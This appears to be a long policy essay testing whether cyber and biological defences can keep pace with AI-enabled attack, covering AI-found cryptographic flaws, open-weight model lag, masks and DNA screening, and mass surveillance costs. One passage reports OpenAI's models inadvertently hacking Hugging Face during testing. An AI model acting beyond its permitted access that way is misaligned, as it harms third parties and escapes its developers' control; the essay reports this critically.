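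### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Each company made its discovery independently, during tests of models it had not released. Because the flaws lie in the methods themselves and not in one program's code, users have to switch to different algorithms. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms that the US government's standards institute chose to withstand quantum computers.

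The two companies did roughly what supporters of adaptation would want. They told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. Their own switch to post-quantum cryptography had been several years away, but they brought it forward to the first half of 2027 and plan to switch critical systems sooner. Defenders therefore have a warning and a replacement before any publicly known attack.

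It is less clear how long the warning will last. Two companies made such discoveries separately in recent months, so a third could soon do the same, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Withholding a method slows people who would have copied it, but not people who run their own similar tests. The companies are also keeping the exact discovery dates private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the adaptation buffer has already been used up.

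Experts had little warning of this. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, gave breaking encryption as an example of something AI systems could not yet do, because it needs precise numerical reasoning. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, but the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now.

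HAWK shows the benefit of early testing, since no production system had to replace it. It is also a reason for caution about quantum-resistant replacements, because they can still have other weaknesses. Switching algorithms also doesn't protect messages already sent, because anyone who recorded the encrypted traffic could decrypt it after learning how to exploit a weakness in the old algorithm.

Users of older encryption have had much longer to prepare. RSA, a common form of encryption, is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit RSA challenge number, a record at the time. Cryptographers had long expected that well-equipped attackers would become able to break 1,024-bit keys.

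US standards barred federal agencies from creating signatures with 1,024-bit keys after 2013, and 2,048 bits has long been the usual minimum. Anyone still using the shorter keys has had more than a decade of warning, so a long buffer does not ensure that everyone will use it to adapt.

### How far behind the open models are

Attackers can use an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, without a company watching what they do or closing their account. The time it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of the buffer. Several groups have estimated it:

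- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model scored on cybersecurity tests where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Barry's analysis is for the research group Epoch AI.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag in general ability at 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.
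- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete.

These figures suggest that open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. They also replace Bengio and colleagues' estimate of a lag of less than a year.

Mozilla's figures also suggest that the gap between open and closed models may be closing. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. The doubling time for open models is 3.9 months, and if both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Both trends are short, so this forecast is weak, but anyone planning defences should hesitate to assume that the present lag will last.

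The lag can overstate or understate the time defenders really have. It starts when a closed model is released, but developers often have the model for months before that, as the cryptography findings show. If they use those months to warn defenders, defenders have more time. But attackers could get access sooner by stealing the weights or tricking a closed model into helping. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A model can also match a test score without being able to carry out a particular attack.

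### How long repairs take

Six or seven months is plenty of time for some defenders and far too little for others. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, has little "patch lag", the delay between releasing a fix and installing it. But critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or even decades. Some systems can't stop running long enough to be updated, some need old software to work with other equipment, and some run software whose maker no longer exists.

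Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once patches were available, organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8 per cent were still open after a year. Changing cryptography takes longer because every system that exchanges messages has to support the new algorithms. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its target for dealing with most of the threat from quantum computers.

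| What defenders have to do | Time needed | Compared with a buffer of six to seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Patch frequently updated software | Little delay | Well within it |
| Fix half of the flaws already under attack | About 55 days | Well within it |
| Fix the last 8 per cent of those flaws | Over a year | At least five months too slow |
| Change cryptography at Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to about seven months from the announcement | About equal |
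| Patch critical infrastructure | Sometimes years or decades | Far too slow |

The comparison understates how long defence takes, because it counts patching time only from when a fix exists, and somebody must first find the flaw and write the fix. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because they can study it to learn what was wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that groups linked to governments have used AI to analyse disclosed flaws in this way.

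Anthropic and OpenAI are also among the organizations best able to move quickly. In the United States, state, local, tribal and territorial governments manage much of the critical infrastructure, which Lohn describes as varied, numerous and hard to defend. Smaller organizations cannot afford large security teams. If Anthropic and OpenAI need most of the buffer, a town's water utility will probably need much more.

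### What defenders gain by going first

Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a strong model before everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. The testers can look for flaws while most attackers have only weaker models.

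AI can already find flaws for defenders. Bengio and colleagues report that in a US government competition, one system working by itself found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities the organizers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. In 2025 a Google AI agent reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting a previously unknown flaw. But finding flaws does not solve the problem of installing patches. Finding a thousand flaws in a water system through an early-access programme does little good if the operator cannot shut down the system to patch them.

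Proofs could help more, because they can rule out a whole class of flaws before the software is in use. The obstacle has been labour, since proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct took experts about 20 person-years. AI systems that can write proofs could greatly reduce this work. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, attackers lose their advantage once defenders have found every flaw, and a proof can bring defenders to the same point without finding the flaws one by one.

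But each proof covers only the property it states. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error does not protect against stolen passwords or a flaw in another component. Old industrial equipment will not benefit until someone replaces its code. Bengio and colleagues think AI could help with that too, by converting old, vulnerable code into safer forms. The US defence research agency DARPA is funding a project to translate programs from C, an older programming language, into Rust, which prevents many memory errors.

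The argument that an attacker needs only one gap, which Hendrycks and colleagues repeat, is only partly right in computer security. Lohn lists several advantages that defenders have, including that they design the network, can monitor it, and can make an attacker get through several layers of protection. For example, one flaw may let an intruder into a plant's office computer without giving access to its pumps.

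Bengio and colleagues point out that hospitals and utilities need AI security tools that work reliably, but there is no agreed standard for checking the quality of these tools. Attackers can use an unreliable tool and try again when it fails. The usual argument leaves out this disadvantage for defenders.

### The result for cybersecurity

People responsible for security do not think they have much time. In June 2026, intelligence agencies warned in a joint statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reported. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning in an open letter, saying they expected many attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat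 warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products and so have a commercial reason to sound urgent, but their estimate fits the measured lag.

The same letter's signatories wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also reported that in July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. A developer that keeps a model private to protect the public still has to prevent it from causing damage during testing.

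In cybersecurity, adaptation is keeping pace where competent people manage software and update it quickly. It is falling behind in critical infrastructure, and even the best-prepared companies will have little if any time to spare in switching to new cryptography. Some serious attacks are likely to succeed, but this is not yet good evidence for the trilemma, because most cyberattacks do limited harm. Lohn notes that many researchers consider their effects so far small and reversible. Bengio and colleagues could not establish whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, even though criminals and governments were clearly using it.

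A digital attack that disabled many countries' grids for months would change this conclusion by showing that such attacks can do damage on the scale the trilemma requires. So would an openly available model that could break widely used cryptography before banks, governments and utilities had replaced it. But the critics would have a much better case if measurements showed that hospitals and utilities were installing patches faster than open-weight models were catching up.

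### Why biology may favour the attacker

Software developers can send a patch to a billion computers overnight, but nobody can immunize a billion people that quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developing a treatment for an engineered pathogen would take longer than creating and releasing the pathogen, and they note that many viruses still have no cure. Because a pathogen copies itself, the damage grows during the delay.

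*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) made this case before *Superintelligence Strategy* did. It adds that defenders need deeper knowledge, because repairing life is harder than breaking it. For example, a vaccine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. AI would help both sides, but on this view the attackers would still be first and stronger. The fast development of COVID-19 vaccines does not refute the argument, because a vaccine may not be able to stop the next pathogen.

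Some evidence suggests that AI is making the necessary knowledge easier to get. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which an OpenAI model did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. They also cite a survey of AI tools for biology in which 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, which is about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools.

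An attacker needs equipment, materials and practical skill as well as knowledge. Early studies that compared people using AI with people using only the internet found little or no benefit from AI on tasks related to biological weapons. A more recent study found a substantial benefit, but it used stand-in tasks, and Bengio and colleagues say that larger studies are needed. It is therefore still uncertain whether small groups can make the worst agents. Whether anyone could stop those agents once released is a separate question.

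### Two kinds of offense dominance

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, thinks people have misunderstood the balance between offense and defense in biology. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organization, he separated two claims that people make when they call biology offense-dominant.

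He agrees with the first point, that attack is cheaper than defence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for well over $1 billion. He compares this with the roughly $100,000 a researcher spent to make a related virus. On these figures, defence would cost 10,000 times as much as attack, or 1,000 times as much if a real attacker had to spend ten times as much as the researcher. He can think of no other area of national security where the ratio is so lopsided.

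The second claim is that the attacker gets through however much the defender spends. He thinks this was true of nuclear weapons before missile defence, but not of biology. To explain why, he imagines a person in a box into which an attacker and a defender can each release one substance. The attacker probably wins. He then imagines ten people in ten connected boxes, where the attacker can infect only the first person. The defender may be unable to save the first person, but can build a wall to protect the other nine.

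A pathogen has to travel between people to spread, and walls and good filters can block it. Heat, ultraviolet light and common chemicals can destroy it. These weaknesses don't depend on which pathogen an attacker chooses, so defenders can prepare without knowing which one it will be.

### Masks, clean buildings and early warning

The 80,000 Hours interview describes a four-part plan: protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection, and medical treatments such as vaccines. The first three are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until the treatments are ready.

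The main piece of equipment is an elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask with filters. A typical one blocks about 99 per cent of particles. It fits most faces without special training, one set of filters lasts six months, and the mask can stay in storage for about 20 years. A mask without an outlet valve also filters the air the wearer breathes out. When two people wear one, the particles passing between them should fall by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. Snyder-Beattie believes not even measles could spread through that much protection.

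The weak point is the time people spend unmasked. Suppose each case of a disease would normally infect 15 others, as with measles, and everyone wears a mask 90 per cent of the time. If people remove their masks at random moments, transmission falls about 84-fold and the outbreak dies out. But people tend to remove them together, at meals or at home. If everyone removes them at the same times, transmission falls only tenfold, so each case infects 1.5 others and the outbreak keeps growing.

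Protected buildings are supposed to close this gap. Filters and ultraviolet light can clean the air, but few buildings have enough of either. For an emergency, Snyder-Beattie suggests filling rooms with an invisible vapour of glycol, a chemical found in theatrical fog. In tests in the 1940s, the vapour reduced airborne pathogens by a factor of up to 10,000, but he expects only about a 30-fold reduction in a real building because fresh air keeps replacing the treated air. He considers the vapour very safe but would like more research on long exposure. He says nobody has worked out how to distribute it in a crisis.

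Masks and vapour help only if people know they need them. HIV circulated for over 50 years before anyone identified it, and an airborne disease that stayed hidden for even a few months could infect most of the world. Suppose infections double every three days. If health authorities notice the disease when one person in 1,000 has it, they have about 27 days before half the population is infected. If they notice when one person in a million has it, they have about 57 days. A system a thousand times more sensitive therefore gives them only an extra month, though that is long enough to deliver masks from a stockpile.

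### What the protection would cost

Respirators of this kind sell for about $50, and Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that mass production could bring the price down to $10. At that price, 30 million of them for essential workers in the United States would cost $300 million. One for each of the country's roughly 340 million people would cost $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over the respirators' 20-year life. That is about a sixtieth of the roughly $10 billion a year he says the United States spends on missile defence.

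These numbers make the 10,000-to-1 ratio a much weaker objection to defence, because defence can cost as little as 50 cents per person a year even when attack is thousands of times cheaper. However, the estimates leave out storage, delivery and replacement filters, and they cover only the cheapest part of the plan. Protecting buildings would cost more, and poor countries may not be able to afford even the masks.

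A larger doubt is whether anyone will carry out the plan in time. In the interview, Snyder-Beattie said that a crash programme could put it in place in about two and a half years. The nonprofit that would make and distribute the masks was still at an early stage. His team later listed mask stockpiles and improvised clean rooms among the projects that still needed leaders. If open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, a programme that long has to begin long before anyone demonstrates the dangerous ability. The practical difficulty of laboratory work may give biological defenders more time than one would expect from the software figures, but nobody has measured how much.

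Mirror bacteria would be the hardest test of the plan. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that their release would be catastrophic at more than 10 per cent but not above 80 per cent. They could persist in soil and dust, so people would be exposed even on an empty street, where only their own masks would help. He thinks there is a decent chance that a 100-fold reduction in exposure would keep people alive, but it might not. There would also be too few antibiotics, since all of US production, including what farms use, would cover only about 10 per cent of the US population. He relies mainly on prevention for this threat.

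### COVID-19 as a test

COVID-19 tested how quickly a rich and forewarned world could respond to a new airborne disease. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The American company Moderna designed a vaccine within about two days, and the first volunteer received a dose in March. Britain started vaccinating the public with a different vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 8 December, about 11 months after the sequence appeared. Testing, manufacturing and approval took nearly all of that time.

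The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 4.5 million deaths in 2020 and 10.4 million in 2021, counting deaths above the number expected in normal years. So about 70 per cent of these deaths came after vaccination had begun. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year. But the vaccines reached many countries late, some people refused them, and new variants spread more easily.

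This record supports parts of both arguments. Defenders designed a vaccine far faster than sceptics of biological defence might have expected, but they were still much too slow to rely on a vaccine alone. Bostrom's threshold of devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths, roughly 80 times the toll of those two years. A disease that spread in the same way but killed 80 times as many people would have killed about 360 million before the end of 2020.

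Snyder-Beattie doubts that a deadlier disease would have spread as COVID-19 did. He told 80,000 Hours that COVID-19 was dangerous enough to kill many people but perhaps not to make everyone take drastic precautions. SARS, a related disease about ten times as deadly, prompted a stronger response, and countries contained it. Fear probably improves compliance, but SARS was also easier to contain because patients mostly infected others after they were visibly ill, so isolating the sick worked well. A frightening disease could also keep nurses and power-plant workers at home, which is why the plan would give them masks first.

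Hardly any of the plan was in place when the pandemic began, so the pandemic was not a fair test of it. The US national stockpile did not have enough masks for essential workers, most buildings had ordinary ventilation, and the virus had spread widely before most governments acted. The pandemic did show that most governments had failed to prepare for a danger that experts had warned them about for years.

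### How little anyone has tested

Bengio and colleagues found the same lack of preparation in their review of resilience to AI risks in general. They divide resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it, and adapting so that the next one does less harm. For a biological attack, examples of the four are screening orders for synthetic DNA, quarantines, stockpiles of medicines, and stronger international rules. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, but there is little concrete evidence of how well most measures would work against threats involving AI.

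They trace this to two gaps. Researchers do not know which AI risks are most likely or most serious, so it is hard to design defences. Even where they understand a risk, few have measured whether the defences work. A shortage of money is part of the problem, because the benefits of resilience are spread across society and no single company gains enough to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute has offered grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience, which could ease the shortage if a large share goes to defences.

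AI developed for defense may also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) therefore recommends building resilience while also delaying and limiting access to abilities that mainly help attackers. It warns that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". This is sensible while nobody knows how well the defenses would perform.

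### The result for biology

In biology, adaptation is not keeping pace. The masks, filters and detection systems that could contain a severe pathogen mostly exist, and the masks at least are cheap, but no large country has put the whole system in place. If someone released a highly contagious and lethal agent now, the world would depend on improvised measures for months. A defender of the trilemma can fairly call this living with a high risk, if small groups can make such an agent.

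But the gap comes mainly from a failure to build defences that appear feasible, while the trilemma holds only if no affordable defence would work. Hendrycks and colleagues give good reasons to expect cures to arrive late, but they do not show that clean air and masks, the measures at the centre of Snyder-Beattie's case, would fail in the meantime. His case, though, rests on laboratory figures, old experiments and assumptions about how frightened people behave.

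Trials could settle some of this. If a city equipped its schools, offices and homes with clean air and respiratory infections fell by a large factor, the second premise of the trilemma would look much weaker for airborne diseases. A country could also practise delivering masks to essential workers and check whether the masks arrived within days and whether the workers wore them properly. The premise would look stronger if infections barely fell, or if research showed that a plausible agent could persist outdoors in amounts that affordable masks could not filter. Evidence that novices can complete the difficult laboratory steps with an AI system's help would mean that the defences are needed much sooner, though it would not show that they fail.

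## Options between total surveillance and doing nothing

Masks and clean air limit the damage after someone releases a pathogen. Governments can also try to stop people from obtaining one, and many ways of doing so involve neither mass surveillance nor submission to a dominant power. Critics therefore object that the trilemma leaves out options, and that a government can apply a little surveillance or policing at the few points where it does the most good.

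### Guarding a few materials and places

Nuclear weapons are the oldest example. Any hardware store sells some of the parts for a crude bomb, but as Nielsen points out, nobody knows an easy way to make the plutonium. Inspectors watch reactors, enrichment plants and stockpiles of nuclear material without having to watch hardware store customers. As far as anyone knows, only states have ever had nuclear weapons.

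Nuclear control includes some policing. States that refuse inspection can face sanctions, sabotage or air strikes, and North Korea built a bomb anyway. A defender of the trilemma can fairly call this a weak form of the policing option. But no single power runs nuclear control, most states joined by treaty, and it applies to one kind of material. If that counts as policing, then policing ranges from treaty inspections to world government, and a society can choose inspections without accepting world government.

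In biology, the closest equivalent to plutonium is synthetic DNA, which researchers order from companies that build it to a given sequence. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026, explained in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats. When the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone with federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for eight years and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. The policy also requires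 benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorized, apart from limited offline use.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside the policy. Screening by 90 per cent of suppliers would stop fewer than 90 per cent of attackers, because a well-informed attacker would go to one of the others. NTI wants Congress to require every supplier in the US market to screen orders. The heads of major AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from groups that work on catastrophic biological risks. Even if Congress passed such a law, an attacker could try a supplier in a country without one.

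Governments can also license the few laboratories where a dangerous technology first appears. After the 2001 anthrax letters to American politicians and journalists, the United States began to require laboratories with dangerous pathogens to assess the staff who handle them, and federal agencies also vet those staff. If only a thousand people have access and they are typical of the population, a willing attacker is very unlikely to be among them. But laboratory staff may not be typical, and the FBI concluded that the anthrax came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. Bostrom also argues that attackers can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the rules concentrate on samples of microbes even though biological information and technology are increasingly the greater concern.

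Narrow controls also restrict harmless work. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) declares that certain research should never be done, at home or abroad. It denies federal money to seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or reviving an extinct one. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the policy, 40 projects that the government halted in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous research, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Excessive restrictions can delay useful medicine, but they directly affect only a few research groups, whereas mass surveillance would affect everyone.

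### Leaving a technology undeveloped

Societies can also choose not to create a dangerous technology, and mirror bacteria are the main current example. In December 2024, 38 prominent scientists warned about the risks and called for safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, including several who had been trying to create these bacteria, now agree that nobody should.

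The agreement then spread, mostly among bodies with no power to enforce it. In 2025 Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety supported the key findings of the scientists' analysis. Hundreds of scientists, ethicists and security experts backed the call for governance at meetings in California and Paris. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work aimed at mirror organisms, according to the environmental news site ECOticias. In 2026 NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association said jointly that such organisms "should never be created". The US policy of July 2026 ended federal funding for mirror life research, but no government has yet passed a law against it.

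Researchers appear to be showing restraint so far. No research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, according to BBC Science Focus, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019.

A voluntary agreement can work even against someone who wants a catastrophe, because that person would depend on other people's science. If making the first mirror cell takes leading laboratories ten years or more and they never start, a small group has nothing to copy. The agreement then keeps the number of capable people at zero, without anyone having to find the willing ones.

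Mirror life is an unusually easy case, however. Its benefits are distant, no army or industry depends on it, and drug developers can make individual mirror molecules chemically without a living cell. When the temptation is greater, countries can break an agreement that nobody verifies. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Scientists also find it much easier to agree that the last step towards mirror life is dangerous than to agree on which earlier step to stop at. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which works on the risks, warned at the end of 2025 that other kinds of bioscience might inadvertently make mirror life possible sooner.

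Dr Perrin, an immunologist whose view the American Association of Immunologists reported (AAI, 2025), also doubts the danger itself, saying that the warning gave too little attention to how the immune system might respond and to the many drugs already available. If Perrin is right, the world is giving up a line of research for little reason. But scientists could restart the research after a mistaken moratorium, while they might never be able to remove mirror bacteria from the environment. This favours waiting even if the danger is probably exaggerated.

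Barnett and Scher want a similar agreement on AI, where the incentives are far worse. Countries would first build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They would later use it to halt frontier development until researchers could justify continuing, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher rate the plan's risks of misuse, war and losing control of AI as low, and its risk of locking in a harmful political order as medium. They admit that a halt would be difficult to implement. Because AI already brings profit and military advantage, goodwill would not be enough, and governments would have to monitor specialized chips and enforce the rules. This makes the plan much closer to the trilemma's policing option than the restraint on mirror life is, though many states would share the enforcement.

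### Looking into the urn

Scientists can agree to avoid a technology only if they foresee it. In Bostrom's picture, inventions are close to random draws from an urn. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that researchers should look into the urn, identify the black balls and leave them there. Engineers develop technologies in steps they can explain by what came before, so researchers could chart which inventions depend on which others, like the "technology trees" in strategy games, and mark the dangerous branches. Surveillance and policing deal with a technology only once it threatens to appear.

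The map could be incomplete. Ćirković compares it to a good mechanic's understanding of a car. No mechanic knows all of a car's tens of thousands of parts, but a good one knows what each group of parts does and which groups are likely to fail. Researchers could draw the map by combining expert surveys, patent analysis and computer simulations. They would score each possible technology on several criteria, using methods that can handle vague or conflicting judgements. Researchers have already applied such methods in the aerospace industry, though charting all of technology is a far larger job.

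Ćirković expects critics to say that the task is too complex, and answers that history is full of feats that experts had called impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright thought no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. These examples show that people achieve surprising things, but they also show that well-informed people make wrong predictions about technology. A map of future technologies would consist of predictions about technology, and leaving out one black ball could be fatal.

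A good map would also be dangerous, because attackers could use it to decide where to look. Bostrom notes that assessing a risk can increase it by producing hazardous information. Nielsen suspects that early warnings about AI inspired several people who were very interested in power to found what became the leading AI companies. The map's makers would have to decide who could see it, and the more they restricted access, the fewer scientists would know what to avoid.

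Ćirković presents the map as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, not a refutation of them, and accepts that in an unlucky world something like universal surveillance could still be necessary. The early warning about mirror life is the best evidence that a partial map is feasible.

### When the ingredients are everywhere

Bostrom agrees with much of this. He suggests that it might be sensible to start making civilization safer with partial measures, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers and improving systems for whistleblowers. But he cautions that these measures cover only some of the possible dangers and may work only for a time. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are everywhere, as in "easy nukes", or if too much of the economy needs them.

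Critics can respond that a world in which the ingredients are everywhere is still hypothetical. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, and building a pathogen from its sequence requires synthetic DNA. But if cheap machines could print long stretches of DNA without any screening, access to it could no longer be controlled, so the new American rules on benchtop synthesizers matter.

Narrow controls can remove most of the risk even if they sometimes fail. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that small groups will gain access to a technology capable of devastating civilization this century, and that narrow controls would prevent the devastation in four cases out of five. The remaining risk is 2 per cent. If devastation means at least 1.2 billion deaths, that is at least 24 million expected deaths. A defender of the trilemma can reasonably call this risk high, but must then show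 that surveillance would do better than narrow controls.

### What the Panopticon would miss

In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. AI systems classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the video goes to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a system.

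Bostrom calculates that a system costing about $140 per person per year could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system would plausibly save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime. But in a country with an average income of $700 a year, $140 is a fifth of what people earn. Richer countries would probably have to pay for monitoring in poorer ones, since an attacker might need only one unmonitored country.

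The system would also have to be extremely reliable. The earlier estimate was about 8,000 undeterrable people worldwide. Suppose all of them can make the weapon, each tries once, and the system stops each attempt independently with the same probability.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success | Expected deaths if each success kills one million |
|---|---|---|---|
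| 99% | 80 | Almost 100% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 | 99.97% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 55% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 8% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 0.8% | 8,000 |

With a bounded weapon, stopping 99.99 per cent of attempts would be a major success, because it would reduce a possible eight billion deaths to an average of 800,000. With an unbounded weapon, the same system leaves a 55 per cent chance that civilization is devastated, and even stopping 99.999 per cent leaves an 8 per cent chance. A society could therefore give up nearly all its privacy and still face a high risk of catastrophe. Surveillance is least sufficient against unbounded harm, where the case for the trilemma is otherwise strongest.

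These figures understate the risk under surveillance in some ways. New people will join the residual as others die. If each of four generations produced 8,000 attackers, a system that stopped 99.999 per cent of them would leave a cumulative risk of 27 per cent. Failures also may not be independent, because a trick that defeats the system once could work for everyone who hears about it. Ćirković also worries that creeping totalitarianism would radicalize more people. If surveillance doubled the number of attackers, the 8 per cent risk for one generation would rise to 15 per cent.

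In other ways the figures overstate the risk, since most would-be attackers would never master a difficult technology. If controls on materials kept the weapon from 99 per cent of them, only 80 would be able to try, and a system that stopped 99.99 per cent of attempts would leave a risk of 0.8 per cent instead of 55 per cent. If health authorities instead contained nine out of ten releases, the risk would fall from 55 per cent to 8 per cent, the same effect as making surveillance ten times more reliable. So even a government that chose surveillance would have good reason to adopt the measures that critics recommend.

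Surveillance of individuals would do little about some other dangers. It could not stop a government from using a weapon, and Bostrom points out that stronger social control may have made past wars between states worse. It might not prevent a laboratory accident, because the people involved would be doing approved work.

### How many innocent people

A system that rarely misses an attacker will tend to accuse innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that ratio would allow at most 800,000 innocent prisoners, or one in every 10,000 people in the world. A selection method that wrongly picked 1 per cent of innocent people would jail 80 million of them, or 10,000 for each plotter.

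The requirement is even stricter if the system judges people repeatedly. To wrongly condemn no more than 0.01 per cent of innocent people over a year of daily judgements, it could condemn only about one in 3.65 million of them on any given day. It would also have to catch all but a tiny fraction of attackers, and making a detector more sensitive usually means accepting more false alarms.

But a false alarm need not put anyone in prison. Suppose the software flags 0.1 per cent of people each day, or eight million. If an officer spends ten minutes on each case, they can handle 48 in an eight-hour shift, so about 167,000 officers would be needed on duty each day. The world could easily employ that many. The number of false alarms is a much stronger objection to jailing people on weak evidence than to checking on them. Bostrom discusses jailing mainly as an emergency measure for a world that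 does not yet have universal monitoring.

He also mentions gentler versions in his notes, though he is the writer critics most often accuse of leaving out such intermediate options. A government could bar people it only weakly suspects from buying the necessary equipment, or make only people on a list of concern wear the tags. In the example above, about 808,000 people would wear them instead of eight billion. These options depend on a very good list. If it included 99 per cent of the plotters, 80 would still be free to try. That might be tolerable with a bounded weapon, but an unbounded one would probably end civilization.

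### What bulk phone records achieved

Nobody has built the Panopticon, so the best public evidence on watching nearly everyone comes from a much cruder system, the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. For years after the attacks of September 2001, the agency collected data on which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified information, published a review of the programme in January 2014.

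The Board found no instance in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and knew of none in which they had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or stop an attack. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. They mostly added detail about people investigators already knew about. Three of the Board's five members recommended ending the programme, and the other two disagreed. Congress ended bulk collection the following year.

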